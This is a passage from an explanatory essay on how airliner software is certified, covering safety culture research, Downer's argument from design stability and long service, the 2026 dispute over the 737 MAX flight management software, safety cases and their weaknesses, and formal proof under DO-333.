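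Insiders may also share blind spots. Critics of the FAA have long argued for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats, which would help people survive a crash. These ideas have made little headway with an agency that thinks of a safe aircraft as one that doesn't crash.

Downer's evidence comes from official audits, published research and correspondence with engineers. It explains well why the FAA depends on trust, but it does not show that regulators judge character accurately, or that aircraft from trusted companies are safer than others. It also does not suggest an easy alternative, since a government body able to repeat the manufacturers' work would need to employ the same people.

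### What safety culture means

The nuclear industry introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that plants had to create and maintain a safety culture in addition to following formal procedures. Investigators of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in the United States, had already reached a similar view, finding that the main deficiencies in reactor safety were in management, not hardware.

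Researchers generally use "safety culture" to mean the shared beliefs, values and attitudes in an organisation that help to keep its operations safe. For some time the idea was more popular than the evidence justified. Sorensen (2002), in *Safety Culture*, a review for advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described a "widespread belief" that safety culture contributed to safety.

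The usual way to measure safety culture is to ask employees about it and average their answers. Many researchers call the result safety climate, though in practice the two terms overlap. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) built one of the more thorough surveys, for American nuclear power plants, in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. They cut an initial 110 statements to 60, which employees rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One statement was about whether employees felt able to tell a supervisor about their own mistakes, and another was about whether safety took priority over production.

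The statements fell into nine groups, including management's commitment to safety, willingness to raise concerns, the quality of training, and a questioning attitude, meaning that staff promptly notice and report problems. Several of these resemble the mechanisms that Rushby and the Berkeley researchers describe. A culture in this sense must be shared, so Morrow and colleagues checked whether people at the same plant answered more alike than people at different plants. They did, though individual employees' answers still varied a good deal.

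### Culture scores and later results

Morrow and colleagues invited 6,333 people to take the survey in the summer of 2010 and got 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97 percent of the country's operating nuclear plants. They compared each site's average score with eleven measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011.

A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and here a negative number means sites with better culture scores had fewer problems. The table gives seven of the eleven measures. Asterisks mark results that would be unlikely if there were no real relationship.

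| Measure | Same year (2010) | Following year (2011) |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety concerns reported to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings on how the site identifies and fixes problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Impurities and corrosion in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
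| Workplace accidents | 0.01 | −0.25 |

The culture score was significantly related to six of the eleven measures in the same year and seven in the next. If culture had no connection with any of them, we would expect fewer than one such result in eleven by chance. The relationships were moderate. In 2011, the culture score and each significantly related measure had between about 7 and 20 percent of their variation in common, calculated by squaring the correlation.

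The detailed results were less consistent than the overall ones. Only three measures were related to the overall score in both years. Sites whose staff rated their training highly tended to have fewer unplanned shutdowns in 2010, with a correlation of −0.46, but the correlation was only −0.09 in 2011. When Morrow and colleagues used all nine groups of statements together to predict the 2011 results, they found a significant relationship for only two measures.

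Some of the measures also overlap with safety culture. NRC inspectors decide whether a finding reflects a wider weakness at a plant, and an inspector who thinks poorly of the staff's attitudes may be more likely to conclude that it does. Reactor shutdowns and chemical impurities are better evidence because they depend less on anyone's opinion of the staff. Morrow and colleagues warn that one survey cannot establish that culture caused any of the differences.

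Studies of other workplaces give results of similar size. Morrow and colleagues summarise three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. The correlations between culture scores and accidents or injuries ranged from −0.22 to −0.39, which corresponds to about 5 to 15 percent of the variation. Culture scores correlated more strongly with how safely employees said they behaved, at 0.43 to 0.61, but employees who rate their company highly may also rate their own behaviour highly.

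It is less clear whether a poor safety climate precedes injuries or follows them. A worker injured last month may well rate the company's safety lower this month, which would produce the same correlation. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), one of the three meta-analyses, found that injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted injuries. Another of the three points the other way, because the relationship was stronger in six studies that counted accidents after the survey (0.35) than in 25 that looked back at earlier ones (0.22).

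Accidents may lower people's opinion of their company's safety, and poor habits may also lead to more accidents. A five-year study that Morrow and colleagues describe found that a group's safety climate affected its members' motivation and then their behaviour. Their behaviour predicted accidents the following year, but the climate score did not predict them directly.

The evidence gives Rushby's argument some indirect support. It concerns people who run plants or work near physical dangers, and the outcomes are injuries and plant events, not software faults. The mechanism could also apply to software, since a programmer also chooses between reporting a doubt and keeping quiet. To test this in aviation, researchers would have to survey software suppliers and compare their scores with the faults later found in their products.

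### Vagueness, hindsight and special cases

Critics of safety culture say the term is too vague to explain anything. *Safety Climate and Safety Outcomes*, a 2019 meta-analysis, called safety climate a robust predictor of safety outcomes but reported little consensus on how best to measure it. Morrow and colleagues add that no established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and that organisations with quite different cultures may be equally safe. Researchers can partly address this by asking about particular habits, such as whether people report mistakes, but a regulator would struggle to justify refusing to certify an aircraft because of its maker's safety culture score.

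Hindsight is a further problem, because investigators who know that a disaster happened can nearly always find signs that the culture was poor beforehand. Official reports have blamed poor culture for disasters including the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, an American nuclear plant, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. According to the NRC, the plant itself named safety culture as a root cause, saying that it had treated symptoms and failed to learn from operating experience. Other plants may have had the same habits without suffering such damage. Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting survey scores first and counting failures later, as Morrow and colleagues did for 2011.

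In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) describe a related weakness in research on high-reliability organisations. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records and then looked for what they had in common. This method can't show that the shared habits caused the success, because organisations with poor records may have had the same habits.

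Leveson and colleagues also think the chosen organisations had unusual advantages. These organisations understood their technology almost completely, and it changed slowly. Safety rarely conflicted with their other aims. For example, an aircraft carrier in peacetime can cancel flights in bad weather. Most companies have to sell something, often by a deadline. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA managers said that safety came first, but they also gave shuttle staff screensavers that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

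Their deeper criticism is that these researchers confuse reliability with safety. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander crashed because its landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification implied it should, and shut the engines down too early. The legs and the software both worked as specified, and the fault lay in how they interacted. Careful people who each do their job reliably can still produce an accident like this. Most known faults in flight software also lie in the requirements.

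The known failures come from setting requirements, where experienced engineers and integrators should help most. This is awkward for the claim that experienced organisations are the main reason aircraft software is safe. A defender can reply that nobody has counted the wrong requirements that experienced engineers caught, so we can't tell from the failures whether they do this job badly or do a very hard job well.

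Todd La Porte, one of the original Berkeley researchers, accepted that the traits they found might be necessary without being sufficient, and that other organisations could not simply copy them. The objection about special cases is weaker for airliners, which have some of the same advantages. Their designs are similar, and major changes come a decade or two apart. But Boeing and Airbus compete for sales, so they lack an aircraft carrier's freedom to stop whenever conditions are poor. Leveson and colleagues also accept that culture matters. They treat shared values as one of several controls on how people behave, alongside rules, procedures and management, and they think organisations can design those controls deliberately.

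Regulators who accept that culture matters still have to decide what to do about it. The NRC's 2011 policy statement encouraged plant owners to maintain a positive safety culture but did not require them to, as Lochbaum (2014) complained in *NRC and Safety Culture*. Rushby would prefer not to depend on culture at all. The 2007 slides argue that a certification regime should work on the basis of its explicit requirements, and the 2011 paper proposes that certifiers look more at the software itself and less at how its makers developed it. Downer's account suggests a limit to this, because someone still has to judge whether a requirement is sensible or a test severe enough, and the people best able to do so are usually the ones who built the system.

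## The case that slow change and long service do the work

Engineers judging whether a test is severe enough can compare the new aircraft with older ones that have flown for years. In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that this comparison does more than the tests themselves to make airliners' safety predictable. Downer's book *Rational Accidents* (2024) applies the argument to other technologies that could fail catastrophically, such as nuclear reactors and deep-sea drilling platforms.

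Airliners do about as well in service as regulators predict. This is a paradox, because tests and calculations should not be enough to show that a system will fail less than once in a billion hours.

### Why the predictions should fail

A billion hours of testing without failure would take a single system more than 114,000 years. Engineers can test many copies at once, but never enough to reach that total. They test parts against easier targets instead and rely on redundancy, meaning spare parts that take over when others fail. If a pump has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in some period, two independent pumps have a 1 in 100 million chance of both failing in that period.

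The multiplication works only if the pumps are independent. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) gives an example in which engineers wrongly assumed that a shared cause would not stop all of an aircraft's engines. A Boeing 747 can fly fairly safely on one of its four engines, and the industry thought the loss of all four so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. In June 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean, and all four engines stopped. They restarted only after the aircraft had descended below the cloud.

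Tests have a similar weakness, because engineers can reproduce only the conditions they think matter. A small mismatch between test and reality is harmless for most products, but it matters more as the reliability target rises. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, calls this the "march of nines". To make a system 99.99 percent reliable, engineers must anticipate whatever happens once in 10,000 hours. Each further nine makes the relevant events ten times rarer, until reliability can depend on a combination of circumstances that nobody has ever seen.

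Designers know no more about these events than regulators do, so new airliners ought to fail more often than predicted. But by an estimate Downer cites, a passenger who took a random flight every day would need 19,000 years to reach a 50% chance of dying in a crash.

### How airliners escape the problem

Downer argues that regulators are really judging the new aircraft's predecessors. They look at how earlier systems performed, satisfy themselves that the changes will do no harm, and assume that the new aircraft will be about as reliable as the old one.

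This works because manufacturers change their designs slowly, a habit Downer calls design stability. Composite materials and fly-by-wire controls, which send the pilot's commands electronically, were both expected to save weight and fuel, but manufacturers adopted them only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

Airlines then fly each type for so many hours that rare combinations of circumstances eventually occur. Investigators work out what went wrong, and engineers change the design. After the loss of two de Havilland Comets in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress had cracked the airframes at the corners of their rectangular windows, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

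Lessons accumulate only while designs stay much the same, because a lesson about one pattern of rivets is useless if the next aircraft has no rivets there. Flying hours also count as evidence of safety only for similar aircraft, and a single type may not fly enough hours to prove its own safety. Boeing's *Changes to the 737 MAX / Additional Updates* gives a total of 200 million flight hours for all 737s, which is a fifth of a billion.

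Downer's main evidence from within aviation is Concorde, which broke with the usual airliner design almost everywhere, from its wings to its alloys. It had one fatal crash in 27 years, but only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, while 737s made thousands of times as many. At one crash in 50,000 flights, someone who flew once a day would have an even chance of dying in a crash within about 95 years. One crash is too few to give a reliable rate, though, and Concorde also flew more than twice as fast as other airliners, so its designers had a harder problem as well as a newer one.

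### Why the success may not transfer

Nuclear reactors have too few operating hours, and differ too much from one another, to demonstrate their reliability through service. About 400 were operating in 2011. Downer calculates that, even if all of them had run since the start of the nuclear age without an accident, they would have only about a tenth of the hours needed to demonstrate the reliability that regulators require. Reactor designs also vary by operating principle, generation, and local earthquake and flood risks.

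After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that the failed designs were irrelevant to other plants. Downer points out that if an accident at one reactor is no evidence about the others, its accident-free years are no evidence about them either. Nuclear regulators therefore have to predict reliability from tests and models, which aviation regulators only appear to do. Downer cites estimates of roughly one serious meltdown in every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far above the rates predicted in official assessments.

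The same reasoning applies to any technology built in small numbers and to varied designs. Anyone who built a fundamentally different airliner would also have to start learning almost from the beginning.

Rushby makes a weaker claim than Downer. Rushby agrees about the limits of testing, and is Downer's source for the 114,000-year figure, but thinks the standard is basically sound and that conservatism is only one thing that may help it. The decade or two between similar generations of airliner leaves time for lessons from one to reach the next. If a radically new airliner turned out to be very safe, Rushby could easily accept that, but Downer would have to explain how its makers knew enough to make it safe.

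### From airframes to software

Downer's examples mostly concern structures and engines, but in one respect the argument suits software better. A program doesn't wear out, and every aircraft with the same version carries an identical copy, so each flight adds to the record of the same program. An airframe's record is harder to interpret because metal ages and maintenance varies.

Similarity to an earlier version is much weaker evidence of safety in software, however. A wing slightly thicker than the last one will be about as strong, and engineers can calculate the difference. But if a programmer updating the fuel software types "less than" instead of "greater than" in the check that compares the two wings, the program will pump fuel into the heavier wing, even though almost all of its code is unchanged. The old version's record would then be a poor guide to the new one.

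Identical copies of software also fail together. On the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, in 1996, the guidance software produced a number too big for the computer to handle, and the computer shut down. Its backup ran the same software and shut down for the same reason. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

Flight hours are also a cruder measure for software. A program may run for a million hours in level flight without running the code that handles an abandoned landing. Total hours are weak evidence about that code unless crews abandon landings often and in many different ways.

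Airliner software changes slowly. *Boeing Avionics Updates* (Jirucha and Matyas, 2026), a set of Boeing slides, gives the dates for an update to the flight management computers of the 757 and 767. Engineers finished their own flight tests early in 2022 and the certification flight tests that November. New aircraft got the update in July 2023, and Boeing released the instructions for installing it on existing aircraft that autumn. The update fixed a fault that displayed out-of-date messages, along with 17 other "must-fix" problems. Until then, airlines handled the message fault with a power-down procedure.

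Certification causes some of this delay. A standard could therefore make software safer just by making every change expensive, whatever its individual objectives achieve. Corrections are expensive too, so airlines may fly for years with known faults.

### The 737 MAX's flight management software

A 2026 dispute over the Boeing 737's flight management system shows how airlines weigh old software against new. The system stores the aircraft's route and guides the autopilot along it. GE Aerospace develops its software for Boeing. Version U13 arrived with the first 737 MAX in 2017, and U14 followed.

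Ostrower (2026) reported in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing's latest 737 Max software versions* that U.S. airlines had avoided the newer software for years because of its glitches and kept the version from nearly a decade earlier. United, American, Southwest and Alaska called U13 the "lesser of the two evils", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Airlines may refuse delivery as FAA to certify Boeing jet*.

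One of the glitches affects aborted landings (Johnsson, 2026, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*). If the pilots break off a landing and then change the programmed route, the autopilot can drop out of vertical navigation, the mode that follows the planned altitudes, and switch to a simpler way of controlling the aircraft's pitch. The Canadian airline WestJet encountered the fault in November 2024, and Boeing described it in a bulletin to 737 operators 21 months later, in August 2026.

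In late September the FAA said it would hold off certifying the largest MAX, the MAX 10, until the issue was settled, BNN Bloomberg reported in *U.S. federal aviation regulator delays Boeing 737 Max 10 certification* (2026). On 2 October a panel of FAA experts concluded that the fault was not a safety concern, because pilots keep full control and see "clear and unambiguous" indications. The fault still adds to their workload at a critical point in the flight, according to Ryan's *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (2026), and Boeing is developing a permanent fix. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on 20 October.

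How the fault was found fits Downer's account. According to Jirucha and Matyas, Boeing began fitting U14.1, which contains the same fault, to new aircraft in February 2022. WestJet reported the problem more than two and a half years later. An aborted landing followed by a change of route is more likely to occur in years of airline flying than in a test programme, even one as long as the MAX 10's 976 flights.

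The airlines' preference also fits this explanation. They chose a version whose faults they had learned to live with over one whose faults they were still discovering, and they were able to insist on it. Aviation Week's *Boeing Rolling Back 737 Software To Keep MAX Deliveries Flowing* reported in September that Boeing was putting older software back on new aircraft because operators refused the latest version.

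But the case is weak evidence that older software is safer. The FAA judged the fault that drew all the attention to be harmless, and relied on the crew, not the software, to keep it harmless. Airlines may have avoided U14 mainly to spare their pilots extra work and retraining. Calling U13 the "lesser of the two evils" also implies that it had faults.

A familiar program also does not protect an aircraft from an unfamiliar one running beside it. U13 was in use during both 737 MAX crashes, but separate flight-control software caused them. The 737 was by then one of the most thoroughly tried designs in the world, and regulators and Boeing had treated the MAX as a modest variation on it. The fatal change was a small part of the design.

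Another weak point is that long service makes software safer only if somebody passes on what it reveals. WestJet reported what it found, but Boeing was slow to tell its other customers, issuing its bulletin 21 months later.

Airlines can't stay with U13 indefinitely either, because the MAX 7 and MAX 10 run only on U14. United, the largest buyer of the MAX 10, said in September that it was not accepting new aircraft with U14 installed.

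### What service can miss

Testing sometimes finds problems that long service has not. After the MAX crashes, Boeing's engineers simulated combinations of faults and found one that could make the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, move without a command. This had never happened in the 737's 200 million flight hours. Boeing changed the software before the MAX returned to service.

Downer thinks tests are useful but insufficient for the most extreme targets, so the example doesn't refute his argument. It does make service experience look less decisive, because engineers at their desks found a hazard that decades of flying had not revealed, though two crashes prompted their search.

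Successful new designs challenge this argument more directly. Downer counts Concorde as the telling exception among modern airliners, which leaves fly-by-wire and composite aircraft among the successes. Yet Slayton and Spinardi, whom Downer cites, found that many aviation engineers saw the move to composites as a radical innovation. Downer replies that the engineers' view mostly shows how conservative they are, and that the military had already tried out both fly-by-wire and composites over decades of use.

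The reply isn't fully convincing. Downer also describes military aircraft as orders of magnitude less reliable than airliners, so their service could expose common problems but could not establish that a technology meets airline standards. Military service helps even less with software, because an airliner doesn't run a fighter's flight-control program. And without a measure of novelty independent of the outcome, a defender can always call a design stable if it succeeds and radical if it fails.

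Slow change is also hard to separate from safety culture, because a company that turns down profitable innovations for decades has something very like one. In the essay on Boeing, Downer says that no regulator can fully enforce the habits behind airliner safety. A rule can demand more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, for example, but somebody has to decide which category a design falls into, and a lot of money may depend on the decision. Managers also have to reject profitable innovations without figures to prove that they are right.

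Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing careful companies that built novel aircraft with careless ones that kept to familiar designs. Concorde may be an example of the first. Downer sees Boeing drifting towards the second. He cites the MAX crashes and the loss of a panel from a MAX 9 in flight in January 2024. The panel filled an unused door opening and blew off, apparently because bolts were missing. Both examples had accidents, which suggests that stable designs and careful companies each matter, but the accidents are also why these examples attracted attention.

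The dispute over U14 is a rare case where caution about changing software can be separated from the manufacturer's safety culture. Boeing supplied the new software and airlines refused it, so the caution came from customers.

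## The case for judging the finished system against stated safety goals

A good standard, a careful company and a slowly changing design may all make software safer, but none of them gives a regulator a specific reason to believe that a particular new program is safe. Reformers want the developer to supply that reason in a safety case. The developer would state what the system has to achieve and argue openly that it does, relying mainly on evidence about the system itself rather than records of how it was built. Reformers ask for an argument, not just a measured failure rate, because nobody can run flight software long enough to measure a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

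The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) is a prominent American statement of this position. It treats software as "guilty until proven innocent", so the developer has to convince the regulator. The report found very little data on how often software fails, which development methods work, or what certification achieves. It therefore rejects the inference that software is dependable because of how developers made it, and calls claims of extraordinary dependability on that basis "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

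The committee instead asked for explicit claims, evidence and expertise. A claim should state what properties the system will have, under what conditions, and how dependable it will be, preferably as a number. The evidence should combine testing with analysis, since testing alone rarely covers enough cases. Developers could then use any method, but they would need enough expertise to know the best current practice and to justify departing from it.

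Process still matters on this view, because version control links the test results to the program installed on the aircraft. But the committee regarded a rigorous process as a way to protect the evidence, not as evidence of safety in itself.

The committee thought that airliners' excellent software record was probably due in large part to the industry's safety culture, and that much of DO-178B's benefit might come from the culture it encourages. A firm from outside that culture could follow the same standard and gain less from it, which is a reason to want evidence that doesn't depend on who built the software.

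The lack of data on which methods work also counts against the committee's own proposal, because it means nobody can show that safety cases make software safer. The committee could say only that developers had successfully applied the elements of its approach for more than a decade.

Some of that experience was British. Rushby's 2007 slides give two examples of goal-based rules, SW01 for air traffic management software and Defence Standard 00-56 for military systems. Under such rules, the developer presents a case and independent assessors examine it. Much of the technique came from the University of York, where Tim Kelly developed methods for building and reusing safety arguments. Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *Combining software evidence* (2005) reported that a growing number of European aerospace, railway and defence companies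 had adopted GSN.

### A safety case for a cargo fire detector

Rushby uses a fire in the cargo hold as an example of a hazard. Designers can add a system that detects and puts out fires, but they must then consider how that system might fail and what new dangers it might create.

Suppose the detector's developer claims that the pilots will get a warning within one minute of any fire starting in the hold. A simplified safety case might support that with four smaller claims.

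| Claim | Evidence | A doubt the developer must answer |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke from any fire reaches a sensor within 40 seconds | Smoke tests in a real hold, both empty and full | Did anyone test a smouldering battery, or cargo stacked against a sensor? |
| The software warns the pilots within 5 seconds of smoke reaching a sensor | Tests or mathematical proof of the program, and timing measurements on the aircraft's computer | Is the smoke threshold in the requirements low enough? |
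| No single broken part can stop the warning | Tests in which engineers disable each part in turn | Could heat from the fire disable two parts at once? |
| The detector creates no serious danger of its own | Trials with dust and moisture, to count false alarms | Would frequent false alarms teach pilots to ignore it? |

The argument is the reasoning that connects these claims to the main one. In this example, the argument is that a fire can go unreported only if smoke doesn't reach a sensor, the software doesn't react, or a broken part blocks the warning. An assessor can challenge this reasoning, perhaps by asking about a power cut, which the table leaves out. In GSN, the claims are called goals, the reasoning is a strategy, the evidence is a solution, and assumptions such as the size of the hold are context.

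The pilots also have to act on the warning. The National Research Council committee wanted developers to treat people as parts of the system and to provide evidence of how likely those people are to behave as the design requires.

DO-178 covers little of this table beyond the software's reaction to smoke. If engineers set the smoke threshold too high for a smouldering battery, the software team could implement it perfectly and meet all 71 objectives, yet the battery would burn without a warning. The engineers who assess the aircraft's safety are supposed to catch the mistake, but they work under separate guidelines. A safety case puts the sensor, the threshold and the software into one argument, so one assessor can see all three. This is probably the reformers' best argument, since most known faults in flight software come from mistakes in the requirements.

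### Arguments written to reassure

The best-known counterexample is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case. One crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and Rushby reports that an independent review found the safety case worthless. A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people may stop looking for hazards they believe somebody else has already dealt with.

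*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that companies that treat the safety case as paperwork tend to write it after the design is finished, too late to influence the system, and it ends up as "shelf-ware". The National Research Council committee also wanted developers to build the case along with the system, partly because assembling the evidence afterwards would cost too much.

Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias even among sincere engineers. People who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that it is, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it is not. A standard gives some protection because it requires developers to run tests they would rather skip.

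Hobbs (2015) wrote in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. Hobbs ran an experiment on whether the notation people use affects the argument they write, and later cited it as some evidence that Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) encourages the bias.

Hobbs (2019) also reported a remedy from BlackBerry QNX in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. The company makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment and prepared six safety cases for it between 2010 and 2016, all of which satisfied the outside auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company told its engineers to argue that the product was unsafe, and then tried to eliminate each objection. The engineers could attack a claim, the evidence for it, or the connection between the two.

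This turned up more than 20 problems that the earlier work had missed. Some were trivial, but others took so long to fix that the company sent its certifier 13 requests to correct problems over time. In one case, programmers were supposed to publish the results of an automated check whenever they submitted a code change for review. They had always said yes when asked whether people followed this rule. But when asked if they could think of a time when somebody hadn't, some admitted that people didn't always publish new results after revising a change. This had bothered them for a while but had never seemed serious enough to report.

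This is one company's account of its own product, and a fresh look by any method might have found some of the same problems. Hobbs accepts that ordinary audits could have found every example in the paper, but they hadn't. The account therefore supports both sides. It suggests that developers can reduce confirmation bias by looking for doubts, and also that professional auditors approved six safety cases without noticing what was missing.

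### Whether reviewers can spot a flawed argument

Outcome-based certification depends on assessors who can tell a good argument from a bad one. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues tried making this judgment on a small scale in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006). Two of them separately read three published safety cases and marked any reasoning they thought was faulty.

| Safety case | Flaws marked by reader A | Flaws marked by reader B | Marked by both | Different flaws in total |
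|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft over Europe with less vertical distance between them | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing air traffic across the whole of European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The readers agreed afterwards that one of the three flaws marked in the Swiss case was sound reasoning, so its total is two.

The gap in the first row exists partly because reader A stopped marking one recurring kind of flaw after the first few instances, while reader B marked every one. But each reader also marked two ambiguous passages in that case, and they chose different ones.

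The flaws were obvious. One claim, that the design of the pilots' training was valid, had four supporting statements, but only one was relevant. The other three stated only that somebody had specified various parts of the training. In the European airspace case, both readers noticed an argument that the whole airspace was safe because each region was safe, which did not address aircraft passing from one region to the next.

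A common way to estimate the total number of flaws, including those both readers missed, is to multiply the readers' counts and divide by the number of flaws they both found. For the European airspace case that gives 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 flaws, six more than the readers found. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to spot, and some are easier than others.

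Two readers are too few to support a general conclusion, and neither was an expert in air traffic or nuclear waste. The European cases were also preliminary. Greenwell and colleagues judged only the arguments, and a system with a flawed safety argument may still be safe. They planned controlled trials with students and professional engineers to see whether a list of common fallacies would help reviewers. The study doesn't compare safety cases with standards. Assessors working to DO-178B may disagree as much as these two readers did, and the stories about lenient assessors suggest that some do.

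A real safety case is also far longer than the few pages of diagrams these readers checked. A safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (2025). The National Research Council committee conceded that its approach would probably need expertise that was already in short supply. The FAA relies heavily on manufacturers' employees even when it has a list of objectives to check. With a safety case, those employees would also have to notice what was missing without such a list.

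Some computer scientists want to write safety arguments in formal logic so that a machine can check them. Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, doubts that the benefit outweighs the drawbacks, partly because fewer people could read the result. A computer could check that the conclusion about the fire detector follows from the claims, but it couldn't detect that a smouldering battery gives off less smoke than the tests assumed. A fire expert could spot that mistake if it were written in plain language, but might not be able to read the formal logic.

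### The argument inside a standard

Rushby thinks the two approaches are fundamentally similar, because all certification rests on claims, evidence and an argument connecting them. Under DO-178, regulations generally supply the claims and the standard lists the evidence. The committee that writes the standard works out the argument as it debates what evidence to require, but it usually doesn't record its reasoning. In effect, it produces a generic safety case for a class of systems.

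A generic case benefits from scrutiny by many experts and from the skills people develop in using a shared standard, while a company's own safety case may have only a handful of readers. Rushby sees this loss of collective support as a real weakness, especially when parts of the case are new. But a generic case may be too demanding for one system and not demanding enough for another, and the shortfall can go unnoticed because the regulator checks only whether the evidence satisfies the standard.

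The scrutiny behind DO-178C was also more effective at testing its list of evidence than the reasoning for that list, since the committee's members agreed little on why each objective was necessary.

In the 2007 slides, Rushby also objects to software levels, under which developers of less critical software make much the same claim of correctness on weaker evidence. Rushby would prefer them to make a weaker claim and support it properly. The developer of a backup fire detector might claim only that it responds to open flames, test that thoroughly, and leave smouldering fires to the main detector. Everyone would then know the backup's limits, and designers could allow for them.

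### Writing down what each objective is for

Even people who want to keep DO-178 have reasons to write its argument down. Another of Rushby's examples concerns MC/DC, the Level A criterion for test coverage. An autopilot often has two identical units. The active unit applies complicated rules to decide when to start rolling the aircraft, and the standby unit copies it. An automatic test generator asked for a test that makes the autopilot enter its roll mode will tend to find the shortest one, which puts the unit on standby and tells it to copy a partner that is entering roll mode. Tests like this can achieve MC/DC while finding very few errors, because they avoid the complicated rules. A human tester would know to test those rules, but the standard doesn't state the purpose of the test.

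In 2019 the European and American regulators set up a task force to extract such purposes from DO-178C and the equivalent standard for electronic hardware. For each group of activities, its members asked what developers do, what that work should achieve, and why. The result, EASA and FAA's *Abstraction Layer* (2023), has 20 criteria, each with a rationale. Assessors can use them to judge whether a standard from another industry would be good enough for aircraft parts, and the task force tried them on one such standard.

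The task force also distinguished between work that directly makes a product behave as intended and work that adds confidence, much as Holloway and Graydon had in their reconstruction of DO-178C. It found the level of detail hardest to get right, because the criteria had to be general enough to allow other methods but specific enough to expose a weak one. Each rationale explains why its criterion is necessary, but this does not show that all 20 together are sufficient.

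Written reasons would also make standards easier to test. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, argued that nobody can show a link between standards and accidents, but that researchers could ask how much uncertainty a standard removes. They would start with a claim, such as that requirements-based tests with MC/DC show that the software meets its safety requirements, and list what could make it false. For instance, the program might attempt an impossible calculation that no test had triggered. Code reviews or automatic analysis would reduce that doubt but raise smaller ones about the reviewer's competence or the tool's reliability.

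A higher software level should remove more of these doubts than a lower one. McDermid suggested having experts check this on paper first, then running experiments with students, and then using real company data. McDermid suspected that some standards, such as the European standard for railway software, would fail.

### Proof in place of tests

DO-333, a supplement published with DO-178C in 2011, shows what developers can do once somebody has written down the reasons for a standard's requirements. It lets them replace some tests with formal verification, which uses mathematics to show that a program meets a requirement for every possible input, not just the inputs a tester chose. A proof doesn't run the program, so measuring how much of the code the tests reached no longer makes sense. DO-333 therefore had to identify the purpose of that measurement and achieve it in another way.

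According to Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, coverage measurement is meant to reveal inadequate tests, inadequate requirements and code that serves no requirement. A developer who uses proof must do four things instead:

- prove that the code meets each requirement, and justify every assumption behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send
- show that the requirements specify an output for every possible input condition
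- show that no output depends on an input it shouldn't
- search for code that answers to no requirement, by human review, because no practical tool can find all of it

This list addresses Rushby's worry about substitutes for MC/DC, because it covers detailed requirements and unreachable code as well as thorough testing.

Airbus began moving formal methods from research into production in 2001. For parts of the critical software on the A380 and A350 airliners and the A400M military transport, it replaced tests of individual program units with what it calls unit proof. An engineer writes each low-level requirement as a mathematical statement of what must be true before and after a piece of code runs. Once the code is produced in a separate step, a tool tries to prove that it satisfies the statement.

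The faulty "or" in the fuel example passed all four MC/DC tests, but a proof would have exposed it because a proof covers all eight combinations.

Airbus replaced unit testing with unit proof before DO-333 existed, by persuading the certification authorities to accept it as an alternative method. Its engineers also had to check the compiler's output, because their proofs covered the source code and not the machine code that runs on the aircraft. They still tested the integrated software, because they wrote the high-level requirements in ordinary language. Even with this extra work, unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, largely because the tools could repeat the proofs automatically whenever the code changed.

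Since 2004, Dassault has experimented with using proof to show that abnormal inputs can't make the flight-control software of its Falcon business jets misbehave. Engineers had previously justified this by hand, which took about one person-month for each release. Setting up the automated analysis took about as long, but the engineers could rerun it on later releases, saving about a person-month each time. The software came in units of around 50,000 lines. One technique, which calculates the range of values each variable could take, proved about 85 percent of the few hundred properties, and a slower technique dealt with the rest.

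Engineers from both companies co-wrote this account with a colleague from AdaCore, which makes verification tools, so they had an interest in the success of the methods it describes. The account gives figures for effort but none for faults, so it shows that proof is practical and can save money, but not that it makes aircraft safer. Moy and Ledinot also accept that formal methods can't establish whether the software requirements correctly capture what the system needs to be safe. For example, a proof that the fire detector responds at its threshold doesn't show that the threshold is right.

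### Three properties instead of 71 objectives

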